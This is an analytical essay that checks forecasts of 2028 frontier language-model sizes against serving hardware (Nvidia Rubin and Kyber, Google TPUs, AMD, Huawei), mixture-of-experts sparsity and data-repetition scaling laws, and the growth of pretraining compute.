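The size of the scale-up system matters far more than any of these changes to the chip. Nvidia also sells Rubin in servers of eight GPUs, and TechRadar reports that each server now has 2 terabytes of memory and 130 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Three such servers fit in the pipeline, which limits the model to 6 trillion parameters.

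A company would lose less than the drop from 240 to 75 trillion parameters suggests. In a comment under the post, Nesov estimates that the 2028 model would use about 15 times as much pretraining compute as the 2026 one, and that moving from a sparsity of 8 to 30 is worth another factor of two. Together these are equivalent to 30 times the compute, which Nesov lowers to perhaps 20 because the later model has to repeat its training data. If the company stays at a sparsity of 8, it loses the factor of two and gains a factor of about 10. On a logarithmic scale, it would keep roughly three quarters of the improvement.

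### Memory speed

For FP4 weights, before rounding down to a whole number of systems, Nesov's rules reduce to

N_total ≈ 75 ms × W − M

where W is the memory bandwidth of one scale-up system and M is its capacity, both in bytes. The ceiling therefore depends mainly on bandwidth.

Rubin Ultra should use HBM4E, the successor to Rubin's HBM4. *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026) lists a capacity of 48 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second for a 12-layer stack. The memory maker SK Hynix has since sent samples to customers, and Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026) lists a maximum speed of 16 gigabits per second per pin. A stack has 2,048 data pins, so its maximum bandwidth is also about 4 terabytes per second by this figure.

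Samsung's version has the same capacity and top speed. Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie* cites a Korean report that this version passed Nvidia's tests in late September 2026. TSMC, which makes the logic die at the bottom of some stacks, is also aiming for 16 gigabits per second, according to Hardwareluxx's *HBM4E und HBM5* (2026).

Nesov's range of 3.6 to 4.0 terabytes per second matches what the suppliers advertise, but he warns that samples are poor evidence of what a factory can make in volume. For example, Samsung began shipping HBM4, the memory Rubin uses, in February 2026 at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin, but the bandwidth Nvidia now lists for Rubin works out to about 9.4.

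The table applies Nesov's rules to Rubin Ultra at three memory speeds. The lowest, 2 terabytes per second per stack, is the standard for HBM4. Ceilings are in trillions of FP4 parameters.

| Scale-up system | Memory | Ceiling at 4.0 TB/s | Ceiling at 3.6 TB/s | Ceiling at 2.0 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, four-die packages | 110.6 TB | 553 | 442 | 221 |
| Kyber, two-die packages | 55.3 TB | 276 | 221 | 111 |
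| Oberon, two-die packages | 27.6 TB | 138 | 111 | 55 |

At the lowest speed, reading a stack takes 24 milliseconds and only two racks fit in the pipeline. An operator could recover part of the loss by leaving some memory empty, as with the GB300. Four racks fit as long as each stack reaches 3.2 terabytes per second, so a moderate shortfall would do no harm. If HBM4E fell 13% short of its top speed, as Rubin's memory did of the listed figure, it would still reach about 3.5 terabytes per second.

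The next generation of memory may be faster than Nesov expects. He assumes 5.6 terabytes per second per stack for HBM5 in 2029. TSMC's target is at least 32 gigabits per second per pin, which would give about 8 terabytes per second per stack even if the number of pins stayed at 2,048. This would raise the ceiling starting around 2030, too late to affect the answer for 2028.

### Google's TPU systems

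Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and connects far more chips in one system than Nvidia does. Each Ironwood chip, the generation announced in 2025, has 192 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of about 7.4 terabytes per second. The largest Ironwood system connects 9,216 chips and has almost 1,800 terabytes of memory, about 85 times as much as Nvidia's Rubin rack.

The systems differ in how their chips connect. In an Oberon rack, every GPU can send data to any other through one layer of switches, which suits expert parallelism. An Ironwood chip has direct links to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. Data for a more distant chip has to pass through the chips in between and uses capacity on every link along the way.

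A message crosses an average of about five links in a group of 256 Ironwood chips, about eight in a group of 1,250, and about sixteen in a full system. If each chip sends the same amount of data, the load on each link grows in proportion to the number of links each message crosses. A company can spread one layer over a larger group, but each exchange then takes longer and each chip gets less network bandwidth.

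Reading all of an Ironwood chip's memory takes 26 milliseconds, so Nesov's rules allow only one group per pipeline, and the ceiling depends on how many chips can work well as a group. With 256 chips, which together have about the 50 terabytes Nesov mentions, the ceiling is 49 trillion parameters. The 240-trillion model would need about 1,250 chips. Google could easily provide that many, but if both halves of the memory are full, reading it leaves 11.5 milliseconds of each step for network communication and everything else. DeepSeek-V3 makes 116 exchanges per step, and a model that made as many would have a tenth of a millisecond for each.

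Google therefore has enough memory for the 2028 model on chips that already exist. Whether it can run the model at 80 tokens per second depends on the network, and can't be determined from the specifications alone. A design that keeps most tokens within a small part of the grid would help, but it would somewhat limit which experts the router can choose. Google could also accept a lower speed.

The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* names Google's newer TPUv8i and AMD's MI500X as chips that could benefit from the gap in Nvidia's lineup. Nvidia plans to sell more Oberon racks.

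### AMD and Huawei

AMD launched its first rack of this kind, Helios, in July 2026. According to Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin*, Helios has 31 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,670 terabytes per second, compared with Rubin's 20.7 terabytes and 1,400 terabytes per second. Because of the extra capacity, reading the full memory takes longer, about 19 milliseconds, so only three racks fit in the pipeline, which limits the model to 93 trillion parameters. The 240-trillion-parameter model would need eight racks and run at about 37 tokens per second.

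AMD's rack is thus slightly better than Rubin's for very large models and leads to the same conclusion for 2028. It may also carry less risk of a late change in specification, because each MI455X chip has 12 memory stacks to Rubin's 8 and can reach its bandwidth with memory that runs slightly below the standard speed. TechRadar notes that benchmarks have not confirmed either manufacturer's figures.

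Chinese developers have fewer options. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China in its forecasts, although Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that the company shipped $2.4 billion of older Hopper products there in the quarter to October 2026. Eight-GPU Hopper servers are limited to models of little more than a trillion parameters.

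The main domestic alternative is Huawei. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) lists 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the Ascend 960, due in early 2027. That is the same capacity as Rubin at half the bandwidth, so reading all of it takes 30 milliseconds and only one system fits in the pipeline. A group of 72 chips would be limited to 21 trillion parameters, and 240 trillion would need more than 800 chips that can all exchange tokens quickly. Huawei plans to raise the bandwidth to 14.4 terabytes per second with the Ascend 970.

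### Memory supply and prices

Even if the racks arrive, companies need enough memory to fill them. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multiyear agreements to buy memory. Of this, $203 billion falls in the financial year ending in January 2028. Agreements this large suggest that Nvidia expects memory to stay scarce, but they also give manufacturers a reason to build more capacity. *Память HBM4E от Samsung успешно протестирована в видеокартах NVIDIA серии Rubin Ultra* (Megaobzor), a secondhand account, says Samsung will raise monthly HBM4E output from about 20,000 wafers in 2026 to 50,000 in 2027.

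Nvidia may also use less memory per chip. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, reports that both suppliers plan to ship eight-layer stacks from the second quarter of 2027, while Nvidia reconsiders the memory for Rubin Ultra. An eight-layer stack has two thirds the capacity of a twelve-layer one, so the same supply of memory dies would make 50% more stacks.

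Shorter stacks would not necessarily lower the ceiling. An Oberon rack with eight-layer HBM4 at Rubin's present speed would hold only 13.8 terabytes, but reading all of it would take just 10 milliseconds, so six racks would fit in the pipeline instead of four. The ceiling would again be 83 trillion, though somewhat lower in practice because each request would have to move between racks more often.

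Memory makers don't publish their contract prices, but Nvidia's margins suggest that its supplies are getting more expensive. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% as it absorbs higher component and manufacturing costs on existing orders. It plans to charge more in its next financial year. Every additional expert takes up memory even if few tokens use it, so more expensive memory weakens Nesov's argument that companies have little reason to limit total parameters.

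Companies are also keeping older hardware in service. According to Observer, customers who renewed multiyear rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Companies with many Hopper servers have a reason to keep selling smaller models.

### From launch to full deployment

Nesov's one-year lag between a rack's release and its deployment in large numbers looks reasonable for Rubin and may be slightly long. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that large cloud companies put the systems into operation in about a month, half the time they needed for the first Blackwell racks. But Rubin uses the same Oberon rack as Blackwell, so its quick start is weak evidence of how long companies would need for Kyber, which has a new midplane and layout.

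Installation may become faster still. Nvidia says partners will deliver complete Rubin units in containers from early 2027, which would cut the work at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. This claim comes from the seller and excludes the time needed to prepare the site or manufacture enough racks, the delays that Nesov emphasises.

If Kyber ships in 2028, most companies would not have large numbers of Kyber racks until 2029. A company that received early racks could use them for its most expensive model by late 2028, because a model with few customers needs only part of the company's hardware.

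By 2029 the largest models will have grown as well. With Nesov's compute and data, that year's model has 650 trillion parameters at a sparsity of 30, or about 210 trillion at a sparsity of 8. Kyber with two-die packages has a ceiling of 221 trillion parameters. As in 2028, a company that relied on it would have just enough room for a model with a sparsity of 8.

Feynman could remove the limit in 2029, since Nesov gives it a ceiling of 1,700 trillion parameters. But that figure depends on optical links between eight Kyber racks and on 576 compute dies in each rack. At 144 packages per rack, each package would need four dies, a design that Nvidia planned for Rubin Ultra but gave up. Without the optical links, each rack would work alone, and the ceiling for the same chips would be only 221 trillion.

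Nvidia may be looking for more packaging capacity. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Intel is close to a deal to supply packaging and wafers for Feynman. The deal and the date of the optical links are both uncertain, so serving hardware could keep limiting sparsity into 2030.

### Which developers would be constrained

The delay would most affect companies that depend on Nvidia, such as OpenAI and xAI. Their 2027 models should be unaffected. In 2028 their models would be limited to between 83 and 111 trillion parameters, so they would have to choose between low sparsity and low speed. Buying AMD's current racks would not change this.

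Google is the least exposed to delays, and Anthropic also has an alternative. Nesov expects Anthropic to add about a gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, along with more of Amazon's chips. If large groups of TPUs run sparse models efficiently, both companies could move to a sparsity of 30 before their competitors. One commenter under Nesov's post predicts that OpenAI will be unable to compete with Google's and Anthropic's largest models until it has Feynman. That is probably too strong, since Nesov estimates that a model with a sparsity of 8 keeps most of the benefit of the extra compute. Google also sells TPU systems to other companies, so a competitor with enough money and notice could buy them.

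Chinese developers would reach the limit soonest. Those that still use eight-GPU Hopper servers are already close to it. The Ascend 960 could raise the limit about tenfold in 2027 or 2028, if Huawei delivers it in volume and connects enough chips in each system. Their smaller supply of pretraining compute might then become the next limit.

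## How sparse models will be and how much training data exists

With unlimited fresh text, Nesov's 2028 budget of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would suit a dense model with about 9 trillion parameters. He forecasts 240 trillion parameters for the same budget. Raising the sparsity to 30 accounts for a factor of about 12 of the increase, and the shortage of training data for the remaining factor of two. Researchers have measured both effects only on models thousands of times smaller.

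### How much sparsity improves a model

Nesov's sparsity factors rest on experiments by Abnar and colleagues at Apple, who trained models with budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP and left 0% to 98% of the experts idle for each token. For each budget and level of sparsity, they varied the model's size to find the lowest loss, which fell as sparsity rose.

Nesov reads threefold and sixfold gains off the paper's charts, which implies that the gain grows roughly as the square root of sparsity. Their definitions of sparsity differ slightly, since Abnar and colleagues count idle experts and Nesov counts idle parameters. In a layer with the paper's dimensions and one active expert out of 30, total parameters are only about 23 times active ones, because every token also uses the attention weights.

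Pope cites an older and less favourable result, in which 64 experts gave a fourfold gain, where a square-root rule would predict eightfold. If the gain grew only as the cube root, which fits Pope's figure, moving from a sparsity of 8 to 30 would give a gain of about 1.6 times instead of 2. The two results may use different measures of the gain. The design of some older experiments also put sparse models at a disadvantage. Abnar and colleagues describe a 2022 study that found smaller benefits from experts as models grew, and a 2024 reply that attributed this partly to training every model on the same number of tokens and keeping the size of the experts fixed.

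To apply these factors to 2028, Nesov has to assume they hold at budgets 20 million times larger than those in the experiments. Abnar and colleagues saw no sign of the benefit shrinking within the range they tested. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that adding experts can mainly change the constants in a scaling law, not its exponents, which would also make the gain a fixed multiplier.

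The newer Amazon experiments in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* agree with Abnar's within the range tested, but their extrapolations differ. Sarkar, Tang and Zha trained models with up to 79 billion total parameters and fitted a formula very similar to Abnar's. Both formulas include a term that depends only on sparsity. As models become sparser, this term falls in Abnar's fit but rises in the Amazon fit, where it sets a floor that larger models or more data cannot remove.

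The difference matters for frontier models. With the Amazon coefficients, and with active parameters and training tokens held fixed, raising the sparsity from 8 to 30 lowers the loss by about 0.05 for a model with a billion active parameters, but raises it slightly for one with 7.9 trillion, the size of Nesov's 2028 model. The second result extrapolates nearly 3,000-fold in size, and Sarkar and colleagues warn that their data determine most of the coefficients only in combination. It shows that two good fits to small models can disagree about large ones, but not that sparsity stops helping.

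*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent and the University of Macau, is more favourable to Nesov's forecast. It concludes that larger models should be sparser, with a smaller share of their parameters active.

### What sparsity costs in training and reasoning

Sparse models take longer to train per FLOP because chips spend more time exchanging tokens between experts. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that on 512 GPUs, their sparsest configuration takes 1.7 times as long per useful operation as their least sparse one. For a five-day run on 32 GPUs, the best sparsity was below the maximum because the extra speed more than made up for having fewer experts.

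If a developer lost that much speed in 2028, 3 gigawatts of Blackwell racks would provide about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, and the model with a sparsity of 30 would shrink from 240 trillion parameters to about 160 trillion. The loss should be smaller in practice because a 72-GPU rack keeps far more of the traffic on its fast network than Amazon's servers, which connect only eight GPUs each.

Loss may also overstate how much sparsity helps with reasoning. Abnar and colleagues found that denser models did better at reading comprehension than sparser models with the same loss. They suspected that this was because sparse models use less computation per token. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, longer written reasoning helped a sparse model more than they would expect it to help a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so reasoning models may recover some of the difference.

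Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues studied this more directly in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025). They found that sparsity helped with memorised facts, but reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter and got worse when the ratio fell too low. They recommend denser models when data is limited. Nesov's 2026 model would have 16 training tokens per total parameter, while his 2028 model would have fewer than two, even counting repeated text. If a similar ratio holds for total parameters at the frontier, a sparsity of 30 would be a poor choice for a company that mainly wants better reasoning.

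### The sparsity of open models

Developers of open models have already gone well beyond a sparsity of 8. Among models from 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, a sparsity of 31. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has a sparsity of about 24, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 23 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B about 11. DeepSeek-V3, at 18, is in the middle of this range.

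These figures show that developers can train very sparse models, but not that they would choose the same sparsity at ten or a hundred times the size. Nesov argues that Chinese developers choose as many active parameters as they can train and serve, then add experts until the model reaches the trillion or so total parameters that their servers can hold.

With total parameters fixed, a model with more active parameters would perform better but need more compute. Abnar and colleagues' results support this: at a fixed total size, the best level of sparsity generally fell as the training budget rose. High sparsity in a trillion-parameter model can therefore be a sign of limited compute.

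DeepSeek-V3 fits this explanation reasonably well. For its 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, Nesov's token ratios give 68 billion active and 540 billion total parameters at a sparsity of 8, or 48 billion active and 1.4 trillion total at a sparsity of 30. The model has 671 billion total parameters, so its developer could not have used much more memory without making it even sparser. Qwen3-235B-A22B fits less well because it has far fewer than a trillion parameters. OpenAI followed similar reasoning on a smaller scale with gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip.

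The largest American models have a looser memory budget and more compute, so Nesov's argument gives no reason to expect them to be as sparse as Chinese models.

### How many unique tokens there are

Nesov's figure of 200 trillion unique tokens is an assumption, and disclosed datasets are much smaller. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds an estimated 240 trillion tokens from before 2023, but that total includes duplicates and worthless pages.

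In 2025, Nesov reached 200 trillion tokens by counting a dataset of 40 trillion five times. Assuming 200 trillion unique tokens is a much stronger assumption, but it could still be right because closed laboratories have sources that the public does not. A commenter under his 2026 post suggests that companies may have collected a lot of code from users of subsidised coding products. The commenter also mentions research suggesting that a token of code lowers the loss about half as much as a token of ordinary language, or less, so the raw count may overstate the data's value.

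Another commenter has argued that very large datasets already restate the same ideas many times. The twentieth explanation of an equation teaches a model little about it, so repeating the whole dataset may bring less benefit than small experiments suggest. Nesov replies that ordinary scaling laws already include this effect, since they measure how slowly loss falls as real data is added. That answers the point about fresh data, but no published experiment has tested whether a dataset of 100 trillion tokens can usefully be repeated as many times as one of a billion.

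### Repeating data or enlarging the model

Nesov's equal split of a data shortfall between repetition and model size agrees only partly with its likely source. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of dense models with 15 million to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They add a penalty for repetition to the usual formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

R is the number of epochs, U is the number of unique tokens and P is a constant fitted to the runs. Another epoch lowers the third term because the model sees more tokens, but raises the last term because the model starts to memorise the text. This penalty is larger for big models and small datasets. In a fuller version of the formula, it also grows faster than the number of epochs, so beyond some budget the best choice is a larger model trained for fewer epochs.

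They tested this by training the models that were optimal under different scaling laws. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a law that doesn't account for the harm from repeating data gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. Their own law gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and that model predicted text clearly better. Nesov's rule gives almost exactly the same answer, since the square root of 10 is 3.2.

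The rule does worse in the other two tests. With 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10^18 FLOP, it gives about 970 million parameters and 3.5 epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend 700 million parameters and 5 epochs. With 500 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, it gives 1.1 billion parameters and 2.8 epochs, while they again recommend 700 million and 5. In both cases, their law makes up more of the data shortfall by repeating data than Nesov's rule does.

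The training method also affects the split. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small and discourages memorisation, cut the penalty for repeating data by about 70%. A developer who uses it can repeat data more often and needs a smaller model. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises such scaling laws for keeping training settings fixed across model sizes, which leads to poor recommendations.

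*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* recommends making up even more of the shortfall by repeating text. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with runs on fresh data, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. With the amount of unique data fixed, the best model had nearly the same number of training tokens per parameter as the best model trained on fresh data, so developers should cover almost the whole shortfall with repetition.

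This works only up to a point. Chai and Xiong estimate that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about

R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, and the loss stops improving near there however the developer divides the compute. At Nesov's 240 tokens per active parameter, the limit is about 10 epochs. A developer with 200 trillion unique tokens would reach it at 10^29 FLOP, Nesov's budget for 2030, and further pretraining compute would bring no benefit.

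But all these experiments used dense models. If memorisation depends on total parameters, a model with a sparsity of 30 has only 8 tokens per parameter and reaches the limit after 4 to 5 epochs. Training the 2028 model by repeating data alone would take 4.5 epochs. A shortage of data could therefore limit model size before either pretraining compute or serving hardware does, unless companies find more data or better ways to reuse it.

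### Why model size grows faster when data runs out

Once data is short, the growth of model size with compute depends on how the developer handles the shortfall. The number of tokens that a model needs grows as the square root of compute, so if the supply of unique tokens stays fixed, the shortfall grows at the same rate. Let s be the shortfall, N* the size with unlimited data, and p the share of the shortfall that the developer handles by enlarging the model:

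N_active = N* × s^p, which grows as C^((1 + p)/2)

If p is zero, the developer only repeats data, and model size still grows as C^0.5. If p is one half, as in Nesov's equal split, size grows as C^0.75. If p is one, the developer never repeats data, and size grows in proportion to compute.

Nesov's figures for 2028 and 2031 are consistent with this. Compute increases elevenfold between those years, and the number of active parameters grows by a factor of 6.1, close to the 6.0 given by 11^0.75.

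The faster growth begins when the model needs more than U tokens, which happens at a compute of 6 × U² / r, where r is the best number of tokens per active parameter. If U is 200 trillion, this threshold is 2 × 10^27 FLOP at a sparsity of 8 and 10^27 FLOP at a sparsity of 30. The threshold is lower for the sparser model because it needs more tokens per active parameter. Nesov accepts that high sparsity is less useful when data is scarce, and a commenter who had argued for much sparser frontier models became more open to his view after this exchange.

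### Whether the best token ratio stays constant

The same commenter objected to using a constant number of tokens per parameter, and recommended Farseer, a newer scaling law in which the best ratio rises with compute. The commenter plotted the errors of the older formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used, using data from the Farseer experiments, which ran up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The older formula explained over 99% of the variation, but its errors formed a pattern that would arise by chance about twice in a billion cases. The commenter was less sure that Farseer, which has nine fitted constants instead of five, is the right replacement.

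Nesov answers that he doesn't rely on either formula. He looks for direct measurements of the best ratio and expects it to stay fairly stable beyond the measured range. He adds that his ratio of 240 is already very different from the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

However, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters for dense models may rise with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found a ratio of about 20 at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Meta found about 41 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They used different datasets, so compute may not explain all of the increase. If it does, and the trend continues to 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the ratio would roughly triple from Meta's value.

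Even the higher ratio would shrink the 2028 model by only about a quarter, to 180 trillion parameters, compared with 42% if data were unlimited. It would mainly worsen the data shortage, raising the amount needed from 4.5 times the available data to almost 8 times.

### Which limit applies in 2028

The table shows how these choices change the size of a model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The calculations use Nesov's formulas, with about 185 tokens per active parameter for a sparsity of 18. At 80 tokens per second, ordinary Rubin racks can serve 83 trillion parameters, Kyber racks with two-die packages can serve 221 trillion, and Kyber racks with four-die packages can serve 442 trillion.

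| Sparsity | Unique tokens (trillions) | Response to the shortfall | Active parameters (trillions) | Total parameters (trillions) | Smallest sufficient hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | Equal split | 9.4 | 75 | Ordinary Rubin |
| 8 | 40 | Equal split | 21 | 170 | Kyber, two-die |
| 18 | 200 | Equal split | 8.4 | 150 | Kyber, two-die |
| 30 | 200 | Repetition only | 3.7 | 110 | Kyber, two-die |
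| 30 | 200 | Equal split | 7.9 | 240 | Kyber, four-die |
| 30 | 200 | Larger model only | 17 | 500 | None of these |
| 30 | 40 | Equal split | 18 | 530 | None of these |

The amount of unique data matters as much as sparsity. With 40 trillion tokens, close to the largest disclosed datasets, even a model with a sparsity of 8 would be twice the size that ordinary Rubin racks can serve, and one with a sparsity of 30 would be too large for any Kyber rack. Serving hardware would then set the limit in 2028 even if Nvidia delivered everything it first planned. A developer could avoid this by repeating data more, as Chai and Xiong recommend. At a sparsity of 30, relying on repetition alone gives a model of about 110 trillion parameters regardless of how much text is available, but with 40 trillion unique tokens this would take 22 epochs, far more than their results support.

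If companies do have 200 trillion tokens, the evidence on reasoning and repetition points to models smaller than Nesov's 240 trillion parameters. A model with a sparsity of 18 and an equal split, or a sparsity of 30 and more repetition, would fit on the smaller version of Kyber with room to spare, so pretraining compute would limit model size first wherever those racks were available. Both models would still be too large for ordinary Rubin racks, but by a factor of less than two, compared with nearly three for Nesov's model.

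## How fast pretraining compute will grow

Nesov expects the largest pretraining run to grow from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026 models to 2 × 10^28 for 2028 models and 2.2 × 10^29 for 2031 models. That is growth of 3.9-fold per year until 2028 and 2.2-fold per year afterwards. A much larger run in 2028 would produce a model too large for even the best racks Nvidia has planned, while a much smaller run would produce one that fits on the racks Nvidia sells today.

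### The measured trend

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. Grok 4, the largest known run, reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. Fivefold annual growth from there would give 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2026 and 6 × 10^28 in mid-2028, three times Nesov's figure. At fourfold growth, the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, the 2028 figure would be 3.2 × 10^28.

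Part of the gap is because Epoch AI counts all training compute, while Nesov counts only pretraining. If reinforcement learning takes half of the compute in 2028, the fivefold trend leaves about 3 × 10^28 FLOP for pretraining.

The trend also has few recent data points. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, to February 2025 and has no estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Nesov's 2026 figure, which is 2.6 times the largest known run, is therefore a guess.

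The sizes of data centres give a rough check. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in a May 2026 prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site (quoted in Willison, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the site now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The whole site could provide 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months if it ran in FP8 at 40% of peak speed, as Nesov's method assumes. Grok 5 must have used less, because the site was still growing in May and SpaceX rents part of it to Anthropic. But a seventh of the present site would be enough to match Nesov's figure for 2026.

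Meta's Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would provide 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. This planned site could therefore train Nesov's 2028 model on its own. The largest single site may stop growing for a while before then. In *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of its posts, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus II until the second half of 2027.

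### Gigawatts per company

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures for its own capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In a memo, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Both end-of-2025 figures are within Nesov's estimate of 1 to 2 gigawatts for a leading company.

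His estimate of 3 to 4 gigawatts for the end of 2026 also looks about right. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, people who know Anthropic's plans expect it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts this year. Some forecasts put Anthropic and OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts each, but Nesov points out that at least one of these forecasts includes capacity that the developers cannot use for training because cloud companies use it to serve the models.

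His figure of 10 gigawatts for the end of 2027 is less certain. Anthropic aims to double its capacity next year, to about 7 gigawatts. OpenAI's internal forecast is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026 and expects 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that Elon Musk would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027, which would require more than fourfold growth in a year. Anthropic rents some of SpaceX's capacity, so adding the two companies' figures would count that capacity twice.

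The companies have signed contracts for far more. Anthropic agreed in eleven months to take 14.8 gigawatts, for delivery over several years, according to a count by The Information cited in ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus in August 2026 (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of that campus would come too late for pretraining the models of 2028.

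Power and labour are both scarce. Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that orders for gas turbines exceed 100 gigawatts worldwide, while factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. Anthropic bought 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators directly, and it now considers sites of 200 megawatts and even 50. Small sites are good enough for serving models, but a 3-gigawatt pretraining run would have to span fifteen 200-megawatt sites and exchange weight updates between them. A company's total capacity therefore overstates what it can use for one run.

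### The share for one pretraining run

Nesov assumes that a single run uses a quarter to a third of the capacity a company had at the end of the previous year. His guesses about earlier runs imply shares of about 25% for OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models and 16% for its 2026 models. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, a quarter would be 3 gigawatts, the amount he assumes for 2028. A quarter of Anthropic's 7 gigawatts would be 1.75 gigawatts, enough for about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP.

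Anthropic's prospectus gives the best public evidence on how a developer divides its compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Free access took at most another 7%, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. In the first half of 2025, serving paying customers took at most 44%.

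This is close to Pope's guess that pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving each get a third, and far from Patel's suggestion that serving gets half. But the 66% also covers experiments and internal use, so the final pretraining run probably gets less than a third of the total. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that large companies use a lot of their compute for experiments to find the best training methods.

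A run that takes 30% of a company's chips for three months uses only 7.5% of a year's compute, even if capacity does not grow during the year. Anthropic's research budget could easily cover that, but the company would give up revenue, since it says that customers want more compute than it has. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, up from $0.40 in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. If that continues, reserving chips for pretraining will cost more in lost revenue.

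Safety concerns can also delay a run. Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At Nesov's growth rate, a six-month delay would roughly halve the compute of the largest run in a given year.

### Chips, number formats and run length

Nesov's 2028 run uses Blackwell racks. Rubin provides about 2.5 times as much FP8 compute per gigawatt, so the same 3 gigawatts would give 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP. The reported delay to Kyber makes a training run on Rubin less likely, because ordinary Rubin racks would then still be among the best hardware for serving large models.

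Pretraining in BF16 would reduce the 2028 run to 1 × 10^28 FLOP, because Blackwell runs at half speed in that format.

Pretraining compute depends as much on the length of the run as on the chips. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. A six-month run at Nesov's figure of 3 gigawatts would provide 4 × 10^28 FLOP, and a nine-month run would provide 6 × 10^28.

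Developers have reason to avoid nine-month runs, because new hardware and training methods arrive during a long run and the model may be out of date by the time it is finished. A nine-month run would also take 22% of the year's compute in Nesov's scenario, instead of 7.5%. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth would slow to about 3.6-fold, slightly below Nesov's rate for 2026 to 2028, unless developers added chips faster.

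### Money and construction times

The run itself would be affordable. Three gigawatts of Blackwell racks hold about 1.2 million GPUs, and running them for three months at Pope's $2 per GPU-hour would cost $5.3 billion. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute for all purposes in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

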